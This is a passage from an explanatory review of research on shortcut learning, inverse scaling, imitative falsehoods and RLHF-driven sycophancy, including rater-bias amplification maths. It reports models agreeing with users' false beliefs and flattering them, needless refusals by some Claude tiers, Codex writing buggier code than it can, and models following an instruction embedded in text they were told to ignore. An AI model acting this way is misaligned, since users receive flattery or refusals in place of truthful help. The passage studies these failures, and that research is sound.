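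Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training data quality affects background reliance as much as model size does. Their figures support this only weakly. Of two ViT-L models with the same patch size, the one trained on a more carefully filtered dataset had a slightly lower share of background-driven errors on new backgrounds (15.7% against 16.9%) and a clearly lower share on shrunken objects (30.2% against 35.5%). But a small network trained on that same filtered dataset had the highest share of any model on shrunken objects (50.7%).

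### Why a larger model can do worse

Sometimes a larger model relies more on the shortcut. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image datasets and varied only the size of the model. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to identify whether the person had blond hair. Most of the blond people were women, so gender was a shortcut. In Waterbirds, water birds mostly appeared against water and land birds against land.

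The team sorted each dataset into groups, such as blond men, and divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data. This method, called reweighting, makes a small group count as much as a large one, so using the shortcut greatly increases a model's loss. They then looked at the highest error rate among the groups.

On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. As the network grew, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group error rose above 60%. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, where the best small model misclassified 26.6% of the worst group and the models large enough to fit all the training data misclassified at least 42.4%.

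A small model can't memorise many examples. If it uses gender to predict hair colour, it will get the blond men in the training set wrong. Reweighting makes those errors add more to the loss, so the model does best by learning what blond hair looks like. A large model can use gender for nearly everyone and memorise the blond men individually, which doesn't help it classify new blond men. Its training loss is then close to zero, so reweighting has very little effect.

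This explains why a large model can use the shortcut, but it could also learn the core feature and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training tends to favour the solution that requires less memorising. In their simulation, the shortcut matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that uses it has to memorise about 300 exceptions. One can calculate from the noise in the core features that even the best rule based on them alone would mislabel about 16% of examples, or roughly 480, so relying on them would take more memorising. Large models got about 55% of the worst group wrong in this simulation, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

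The simulation also shows that whether a shortcut is rewarded depends on the objective. Without reweighting, the shortcut is right more often than the core features, so even a perfect fit would use it. Reweighting makes the shortcut incidental, because it then matches the label only half the time and a perfect fit would drop it. Even so, a large model trained on a small sample can still use it.

Discarding data worked better than reweighting it. Suppose one keeps the 300 exceptions and only 300 of the other examples. The shortcut still requires a model to memorise 300 examples, but the best core rule now requires less memorisation because it mislabels only about 95. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in the simulation, larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones. On real images, a large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model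 trained on all of it.

Pre-training most likely explains why these results differ from those of Tu and colleagues, whose larger models did better on exceptions without any reweighting. A language model that has already learned a good deal of grammar can probably find a rule that covers most of the exceptions, which leaves less to memorise. The CelebA networks had only the celebrity photographs to learn from. But the Waterbirds models started from features that another network had learned on other images, so pre-training does not guarantee that larger models will do better on exceptions.

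### Language models with the same data and different sizes

Post-training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers assemble the data from many sources, each with its own quirks. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces odd behaviour in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public, to these quirks. Tülu 3 sometimes answers in code when a question uses very formal words. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

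Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights, all trained on the same example answers, so they differ in little besides size. Murray and colleagues tested them for three habits: giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, leaving out any introduction if the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and changing the layout of a maths solution if the question came with a character's backstory. For each habit, the team added the trigger to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared. All three models had clearly learned the habits. The smallest showed them most consistently, but the habits did not decline steadily with size.

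Some of these habits are rewarded shortcuts rather than incidental ones that scale failed to remove. In another example from the same study, Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths questions with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in 93% of the training answers to such questions, so a perfect imitator would use it 93% of the time. The objective rewards that habit, so there is no reason to expect a larger model to lose it. The short answers in Malay may also be rewarded, if the training answers in Malay were short.

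Other habits look more like undetermined shortcuts. Training data usually shows when a behaviour should occur, but less often when it shouldn't. Tülu 3's training data included about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with an answer explaining that he didn't. The model later denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Those answers fit a rule of denying every claim of this form as well as they fit a rule of denying only the false ones.

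The same study tested commercial models current at the start of 2026. An automated search looked for prompts that triggered a behaviour in the wrong context, and the team counted how many of its 75 best finds were real failures. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family has three tiers, from the small Haiku through Sonnet to the most capable, Opus. The share of finds in which the model contradicted the user without good reason fell from 52% for Haiku to 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus. Needless refusals fell from 100% for Haiku and Sonnet to 1% for Opus. Two other failures did not fall steadily across the tiers. The share in which the model focused on a task and ignored something else the user needed, such as comfort, was 12% for Haiku, 91% for Sonnet and 39% for Opus, and the share with unnecessary code was 28%, 15% and 32%.

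These percentages come from a determined search for failures, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would run into the problem. Anthropic also doesn't publish the sizes or training data of its models, and the tiers may differ in much more than size. Still, the failures were not flukes, since they generally recurred in tens of percent of cases when the team reworded the prompts and sampled new answers.

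Haiku's answers about simple sums can depend heavily on the wording of the question. It answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" In a similar case, it called 5+8=13 incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. It could evidently add the numbers, so improving its arithmetic would not have fixed the error.

### More training and longer reasoning

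More training can reduce reliance on irrelevant details even if the model stays the same size. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 maths problems, with and without one or two useless facts added to each. For example, they might add "given that a = 7 and b = −5" to a question about the values of a function that contains neither letter. They measured what fraction of its original accuracy each model lost.

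A model with 3 billion weights lost 39% at first, but only about 17% after 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scored its final answers to other maths problems. A program that checks final answers gives no credit for a solution that goes wrong because of a useless number, so training can discourage this shortcut without anyone identifying it in advance. It is less clear that this explains the improvement here, because ordinary maths problems usually contain few useless numbers. The model may simply have become more reliable at maths in general.

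Fu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-weight model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, a method called distillation. It did better on the original problems than a model trained on the same data with verifiable rewards, but worse on the problems with useless facts. Choosing between the two models by their scores on the original problems alone would therefore have favored the one that was easier to distract.

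Verifiable rewards do not always remove a shortcut. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets often uses LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of the dataset's answers use mathematical software that Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model invoked the software 50% more often, made up its output, and got more answers wrong. This habit persisted after a round of reinforcement learning on maths problems, although wrong answers earned no reward. Other habits grew stronger or weaker during the later stages of training, and the team found no way to predict which.

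A model can also use more computing power after training, by reasoning at greater length before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes results worse. In one task, a model predicted students' grades from facts such as how long they studied and slept and how stressed they were. Study time had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73.

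Without any examples to learn from, Claude Opus 4 at first based its predictions mostly on study time. As its reasoning budget grew, it relied more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. These factors sound plausible, which may be why the model gave them more weight when it reasoned longer. Three of the nine models got consistently worse with a larger budget, one improved, and the rest gave mixed or flat results. When the models chose how long to reason, only two showed a clear decline.

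In a simpler task, the prompt describes an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer about the prompts with irrelevant probabilities. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers to the hardest of these prompts. The DeepSeek result doesn't prove that length caused the errors, since difficulty with a question may itself lead a model to write more. The experiments that set a reasoning budget are better evidence of causation.

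OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions, but when a trivial counting question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, it often tried to solve the puzzle instead. Adding irrelevant material made it *more* accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. But longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. Accuracy also declined little with longer reasoning on tasks where larger models had done worse in an earlier competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, so increasing model size and lengthening reasoning seem to reduce accuracy on different tasks.

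Longer reasoning doesn't change a model's weights or give it new evidence, so a model that starts with a mistaken idea about which facts matter may just elaborate on it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also tested prompts that included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades. With these examples, all the models predicted more accurately, and Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study time however long it reasoned.

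### When scale helps

Collecting more data from the same source helps only if that source includes the exceptions. Ten times as many sentence pairs like those in MNLI would include about 7,000 exceptions to the word-overlap rule, but ten times as many photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would still include very few empty bird feeders. If a source leaves out the exceptions, somebody has to add them. Murray and colleagues did this for the questions about inventors by training models on extra examples in which the claim was true. The models then denied fewer true claims and still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

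Training also has to continue for long enough. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The same model reached 62.5% on HANS here, compared with 53.8% in an earlier study that stopped training sooner. Developers who end training when the ordinary test score levels off may therefore stop while the model is still learning from the exceptions.

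More exceptions to the shortcut in the training data can lead a larger model to learn the intended rule instead of memorising the exceptions. So can pre-training that makes the rule easier to learn. Adding weights while the dataset stays small and imbalanced may lead the model to memorise the exceptions, as it did on CelebA.

All of this applies separately to each trained part of a system. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect melanoma on top of a CLIP model adapted for skin images. The classifier learned to associate a red tint with "not melanoma", and adding red to the test images reduced its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then kept the same CLIP model but retrained the classifier with random variation in the component that represented redness, so that the tint no longer predicted the diagnosis. After retraining, adding red reduced accuracy on melanomas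 by about 5 percentage points instead of 21.

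## Do better imitators repeat more human errors?

A next-word predictor that fits its source perfectly gives each continuation the probability it has in that source. Suppose 60% of the texts answering some question give a popular wrong answer and 40% give the right one. If each answer is a single token, a model that matches those frequencies has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 1.82 for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 95%. The objective therefore rewards repeating the error, and a closer fit should make the error more common.

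Always outputting the likeliest continuation can make this worse, because a misconception that appears in 60% of the texts then becomes the answer every time. But the relevant frequency is how often the misconception follows the particular text in the prompt. A page that debunks myths usually gives a different answer from a chat forum, and a perfect imitator would distinguish between the two. The same objective can therefore reward an error after one prompt and penalise it after another.

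### A sum and a superstition

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was an early direct test of this idea. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is actually 152,643. People rarely write that wrong product, so a model that fits human text better should make fewer such errors. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror," a larger one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest model's answer is an imitative falsehood, which is Lin and colleagues' term for a false answer that the training text makes likely. They predicted inverse scaling on questions that prompt such answers, meaning that performance gets worse as models grow.

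Their test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, all of which they expected some people to get wrong. They tried an initial batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family, larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, was truthful 27% of the time, 17 percentage points below a model 60 times smaller.

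These scores count "No comment" and irrelevant remarks as truthful, which makes small models look more truthful than they are. If we use the paper's figures to count only informative answers, about 19% were true for the smallest GPT-Neo/J model and 20% for the largest. For GPT-3 the figures were 20% and 19%. So the larger models scored lower mostly because they answered more of the questions, and they were about as likely to be right when they did. Uninformative answers also account for most of the best model's 58%. That model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. The prompt raised its score from 20% to 58%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

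The multiple-choice version is better evidence of inverse scaling. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to a set of true and false answers, so a model can't score points by dodging the question. The largest GPT-Neo/J model still did 12% worse than the smallest, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so odd phrasing, rather than imitation, might have caused the errors. To check, they changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but made it a question about ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these matched controls in every family, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little, and the largest models still did worse than smaller ones. The GPT-Neo/J models showed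 the same trend as GPT-3, though nobody had used them to select questions.

These checks cannot rule out a weakness related to what the questions mean. For example, one question is about a reasonable defence against someone you suspect of being a vampire. A model might answer badly because it tends to accept whatever a question presupposes. A control question without the vampire removes both the misconception and the false presupposition. The checks also don't measure how often each misconception is stated in the training text, so they support the imitation account only indirectly.

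### Bugs that follow bugs

Code allows a similar test, and a program can check the answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models trained further on Python code from GitHub. They compared what Codex wrote after prompts containing correct code and after prompts containing subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Larger models wrote correct code more often even after buggy prompts, but the gap between the two conditions grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code helped only a little.

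Chen and colleagues call this misalignment rather than incompetence. They define a model as misaligned if it outputs something other than what the user wants, even though it can produce the better output and can tell when the user wants it. Codex's results after clean prompts showed that it could write better code. For the second condition, they assumed that a little extra training would teach the model to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

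They also considered whether this was a robustness failure, in which the model does worse because the input is unfamiliar. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. If buggy code on GitHub tends to precede more buggy code, even a perfect imitator would write worse code after a buggy prompt, and the training objective would reward the errors.

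The gap could grow with model size even if larger models were no more sensitive to bugs, so its growth is weaker evidence than it looks. On a standard set of programming problems, a Codex model with 300 million weights solved 13.2% and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If bugs in the prompt reduced every model's successes by a third, the gap would grow from 4.4 to 9.6 percentage points. Still, if unfamiliarity were the cause, a better-fitted model should close the gap, and this did not happen.

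In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, each paired with its later fix. They searched for both versions in the Stack v2, a huge public collection of code used to train all five models they tested. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. The team then gave each model the code that came before each buggy line, generated five continuations, and counted exact matches.

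The models reproduced the bug more often than the fix whether or not either version was in the training data. They did so most when the data contained only the bug, and seeing only the fix helped little. Perplexity, which is another form of the training loss, similarly depended on which version the models had seen. StarCoder2-7B, for example, favoured the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix was in the data, but in 44% when only the bug was. The three sizes of StarCoder2, with 3, 7 and 15 billion weights, behaved much alike, so scale neither removed the preference for bugs nor clearly strengthened it.

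Exposure probably explains only part of the models' preference for bugs. Bugs that appeared without their fix had survived more than twice as many revisions as the average bug in the study, so they may have been harder to spot. Fixes also tend to be longer, and a longer line is harder to match exactly. Copying cannot explain why models preferred bugs they had never seen. Every bug in the collection began as a mistake that came naturally to a programmer at that point in the code, so a model that imitates programmers may make the same mistake without having seen that instance. The collection leaves out lines that programmers got right the first time, so the results don't show how often models write bugs in general.

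*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a pattern in long factual answers that resembles the Codex gap. In the Qwen3 family, the chance that an unsupported claim followed a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest model compared. After an unsupported claim, the chance of another was 1.08 times as high in the smallest model and 1.71 times as high in the largest, which works out to about 80% and 50%. The largest model was therefore more reliable in both cases, but an error raised its risk of another by more. Imitation could contribute, since a text with one invented fact may well contain others. Chakrabarti instead proposes that each error causes a lasting difference between the model's predictions of what comes next and a stronger model's. Narrowing the spread of that difference removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims.

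### Eleven tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest for tasks of this kind. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize. The organisers gave no first or second prizes, partly because many tasks did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in practice. They propose four causes for the failures, and the last column of the table applies the perfect-fit test to each.

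| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the error | Would a perfect imitator make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted imitation | 1 | Rejecting a valid argument of a type that people often get wrong | Yes, if the source usually gets it wrong |
| Strong prior | 4 | Ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when told to end it with "heavy" | Probably not |
| Distractor task | 4 | Choosing "dog" when asked what a beagle is *not* | Probably not |
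| Misleading worked examples | 2 | Judging a bet by its result instead of its odds | The examples don't settle it |

McKenzie and colleagues also count the TruthfulQA and Codex results as unwanted imitation. In these cases, the objective rewards the error if the source contains it often enough.

The strong-prior errors probably come from an incidental shortcut, even though they also involve repeating familiar text. People who write down an instruction to change a quotation usually go on to change it, and a perfect imitator would take the whole prompt into account. The shortcut of giving the familiar ending survives because exceptions are rare, as they are for the word-overlap rule in MNLI. The distractor errors are incidental too, since someone who writes out a quiz question containing "not" normally gives an answer that allows for it.

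In the betting task, the prompt contains ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Judging by results fits these examples as well as judging by odds does, so the examples don't determine whether to use the shortcut of judging by results. Gopher's tendency to generate a question before evaluating 6 + 2 is similarly undetermined.

The one prize-winning example of unwanted imitation is weak evidence that better imitators repeat more human errors. A typical question states that if John has a pet then John has a dog, adds that John doesn't have a dog, and asks whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. The right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". Small models scored close to 100% and large ones close to zero, but a model that always outputs "Yes" would get a perfect score without following the argument. The larger models may have learned a human fallacy,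 or they may just have defaulted to "No".

### When the trend reverses

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance still got worse on four tasks, improved throughout on one, and fell and then rose on the other six.

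Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. A small model can do neither and guesses. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but misses the "not", so it does worse than guessing. A large model accounts for the "not". They did not test this explanation, but it fits an incidental shortcut that takes some capability to learn and more to overcome.

A task with a U-shaped curve may still be unsolved. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. On the four tasks where performance had still been falling as models grew, adding one solved example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat. This suggests that the larger models could often do the intended task but had not worked out from the instructions what it was.

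GPT-4 reversed some trends but not others. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that accuracy on the betting task fell across the company's earlier models, but GPT-4 got everything right. GPT-4 also answered the questions about John's pets almost perfectly. On the altered quotations, however, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

The perfect-fit test correctly suggests that more capable models can overcome distractors, but it does not explain why the one task attributed to imitation improved while the altered quotations, where the error is probably incidental, got worse. McKenzie and colleagues expected the trend to reverse on tasks with distractors or misleading examples, and thought the other two kinds of task were harder to predict. If the famous version of a quotation vastly outnumbers altered ones in the training data, further training might for a long time strengthen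 the habit of repeating it, before the rare exceptions have any effect.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In another task, the model sees several examples of sentences being copied or capitalised and is told to ignore any instructions in the sentences that follow. The next sentence is an instruction, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves. Models improved at this task up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training and then got worse, apparently because they had become better at following instructions and so followed the one they should have ignored. Some of the worst results came from models with extra training to follow instructions.

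This makes it risky to extend a trend from small models to larger ones. Lin and colleagues drew a straight line through the multiple-choice scores of three InstructGPT models. The line implied that a model with 10²⁰ weights, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48%, compared with 95% for a person. They warned that three points were too few to support a conclusion and that real progress would probably be faster.

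### What changed the scores

The trend on TruthfulQA has also reversed. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on the benchmark's multiple-choice version with a measure of general capability across many models. The correlation was 0.81 for chat models and 0.70 for base models, which have had no post-training. The positive correlation for base models suggests that better imitation does not always mean more falsehoods.

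One possible reason is that better models make more use of context. TruthfulQA's questions sound like questions people ask in order to correct a myth, and the sources for its answers include Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. A model that recognises this kind of question may predict the correction. The training text has also changed. Gopher, whose developers filtered its data more heavily for scientific and other high-quality sources, was among the first models to score higher on TruthfulQA at the largest sizes. It was still trained to imitate text, but popular errors were probably less common in that text.

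Some unwanted patterns faded, but *Safetywashing* also found that more capable base models were more likely to repeat whatever answer the user preferred, even without training on approval ratings.

Post-training explains part of the improvement. In the clearest early comparison, Anthropic trained a model to respond as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. With this training, the largest versions improved on TruthfulQA. Without it, scores fell with size, as they had for GPT-3. In later tests by the TruthfulQA team, base models scored well below chat models of similar general capability. OpenAI reports that post-training made GPT-4 more factual but hardly changed its exam results. This suggests that the model's knowledge came mostly from text prediction, and that post-training affected whether the model used it.

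A different objective does not guarantee more truthful answers, though. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested several models before and after training on human preferences and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. Most of the drop came from the first stage of training, in which the models learned to imitate example answers. The new objective has to favour true answers over popular ones, which human ratings and tests that give credit for lucky guesses may not do.

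Later scores on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret because its questions and answers are public and can end up in training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that includes TruthfulQA, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training set, and it left BIG-bench out of its published results. The leaked parts may not have included TruthfulQA. If the training data does contain the answers, even a perfect imitator would score well on the 817 questions, but it could still repeat misconceptions that the test doesn't cover.

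The multiple-choice format also had a flaw. Several wrong options often paraphrase one another, so a model that sees all the options at once can do well by picking the odd one out. TruthfulQA therefore now has a version with one true and one false option per question. Models ranked much as before, which suggests that they had not relied heavily on the trick. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably came close to human performance. In both formats, the model only chooses between answers written by someone else. There is much less evidence about whether larger base models have also stopped repeating misconceptions when they write their own answers.

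## How does training on human approval reward flattery?

A chatbot can learn flattery even if raters prefer agreement only slightly, because RLHF can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the chatbot. But ratings may not be the only cause, since the first large study of flattery found it in models not yet trained on human approval.

### Early evidence

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write test questions. In the sycophancy questions, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on politics, philosophy or language-technology research. According to the summary of the result in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating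 Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large pretrained models already agreed with users in this test, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

Text prediction could reward this kind of agreement, because people who state an opinion online are often replied to by others who share it. Later tests gave mixed results. Yao and colleagues report that in 2023 a blogger called nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. That same year, Jerry Wei and colleagues found it in Google's large PaLM base models. In both cases, models trained to follow instructions agreed more than the base models did.

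Sharma and colleagues found that five chatbots gave warmer comments on work the user had written or liked. To look for a cause in the ratings, they took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance that they preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

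They then used 266 popular misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with. It preferred a persuasive endorsement of the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The team had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model, so these figures apply to endorsements selected to score well rather than to typical answers. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

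Using this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased towards what the user liked, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

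### How training multiplies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training on a reward should increase agreement and when it should reduce it. RLHF usually balances two aims, a high reward and staying close to the starting model. If training finds the best possible balance, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

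where β (beta) is the optimization pressure. At β = 0 the model doesn't change, and as β rises, the reward counts for more. Only the product of the two matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose that agreeing with a user's false belief gets a reward of 1, and correcting it gets 0. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by 2.72 and leaves the weight of corrections unchanged. If the starting model wrongly agrees 20% of the time, the new weights are 0.54 for agreement and 0.80 for correction, so the trained model agrees 0.54/1.34, or 40%, of the time. The last column of the table starts from a model that wrongly agrees only 1% of the time.

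| Optimization pressure | Wrong agreement, starting at 20% | Wrong agreement, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 40% | 3% |
| β = 2 | 65% | 7% |
| β = 5 | 97% | 60% |

Secure knowledge protects the model only when the training pressure, β, is mild. Training multiplies the odds that the model agrees with a user's error by e^β, whatever the starting odds, so a low starting rate only delays the change. Agreement reaches 50% at a β of about 1.4 if it starts at 20%, 4.6 if it starts at 1%, and 9.2 if it starts at 0.01%. Cutting the starting rate from 1% to 0.01% therefore only doubles the pressure needed to reach 50%.

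Shapira and colleagues write the change in the agreement rate as

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *p* is the starting rate, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of e^(β × reward) among agreeing answers and corrections, and *Z* is the average over all answers. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. They conclude that a starting model's confidence in its knowledge can effectively eliminate the amplification. The table shows the limit of that claim, because *m*₁ grows exponentially with β and eventually outweighs a small *p*(1 − *p*).

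Their general result covers any behaviour and any pattern of rewards. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with e^(β × reward) among the starting model's own answers, that is, when the answers that show it tend to be the ones training makes more likely.

Under weak pressure, when β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

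Strong training can increase agreement even when weak training reduces it, because a few exceptional scores then count for more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreement averages only 0.3, so weak training discourages it, and the rate falls from 20% to 17% at β = 0.5. At β = 2 the rate rises to 58%, almost all of it from charming answers, but a developer who stopped at β = 0.5 would conclude that the reward was working.

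Picking the best of *N* answers has a similar effect. If agreement always scores higher, the system returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the *N* attempts agrees. If a model wrongly agrees in 1% of its attempts, the system returns a wrongly agreeing answer about 8% of the time with 8 attempts and 47% with 64.

### From raters to the reward

The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 1 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. Sharma and colleagues found a smaller bias. If raters preferred agreement 56% of the time, the gap would be only 0.24, and a model that initially agreed wrongly 20% of the time would do so 24% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 5 and 74% at β = 10. So a slight preference for agreement can produce much more flattery, but only when β is high.

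Shapira and colleagues prove a more general link between raters' preference for agreement and the reward model's. For each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correction, they convert the share of raters who prefer agreement into log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), then average the results across all pairings. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections. If it can't, a positive average still guarantees a positive gap when the average exceeds a threshold that depends on the reward model's average error.

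Training on human approval can reduce agreement even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare a correction with each of ten agreeing answers. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd, and they prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds of preferring it are slightly negative, so weak training would reduce agreement.

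This proof assumes unlimited ratings and a perfectly fitted reward model, as the perfect-fit test does. Flattery that comes from raters' preferences is therefore a rewarded shortcut.

Raters may prefer a false answer because they like its supportive tone, even when they don't share the belief, or because they hold the same misconception themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that separate raters would produce less sycophantic models. Users seem to enjoy agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

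### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. For every prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher for the rest.

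They next had a model answer the prompts freely and used a reward model to pick the best of *N* answers. As *N* grew, the picked answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that a reward model's preferences shape behaviour. It is weaker evidence that those preferences came from human ratings, because the team did not trace them back to particular ratings.

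*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase in sycophancy that this account doesn't seem to explain. The researchers asked models factual questions and then objected to their correct answers, for instance with "Are you sure?" The open model OLMo 3 gave up its answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. That training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

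The chosen and rejected answers in those pairs endorsed the user's position about equally often, roughly 6% of the time. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact.

Blank and colleagues instead trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo 3's rate to 35%. When the labels were swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models used to write answers, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in strongly predicted the trained model's rate.

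Preference training can therefore produce sycophancy even if nobody prefers sycophantic answers. By the perfect-fit test, this case looks closer to an undetermined shortcut than a rewarded one, because the data contained very few examples of how to respond when a user objects. Training apparently made OLMo 3 behave more like the larger Qwen model in general, including in situations the preference pairs did not cover.

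### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

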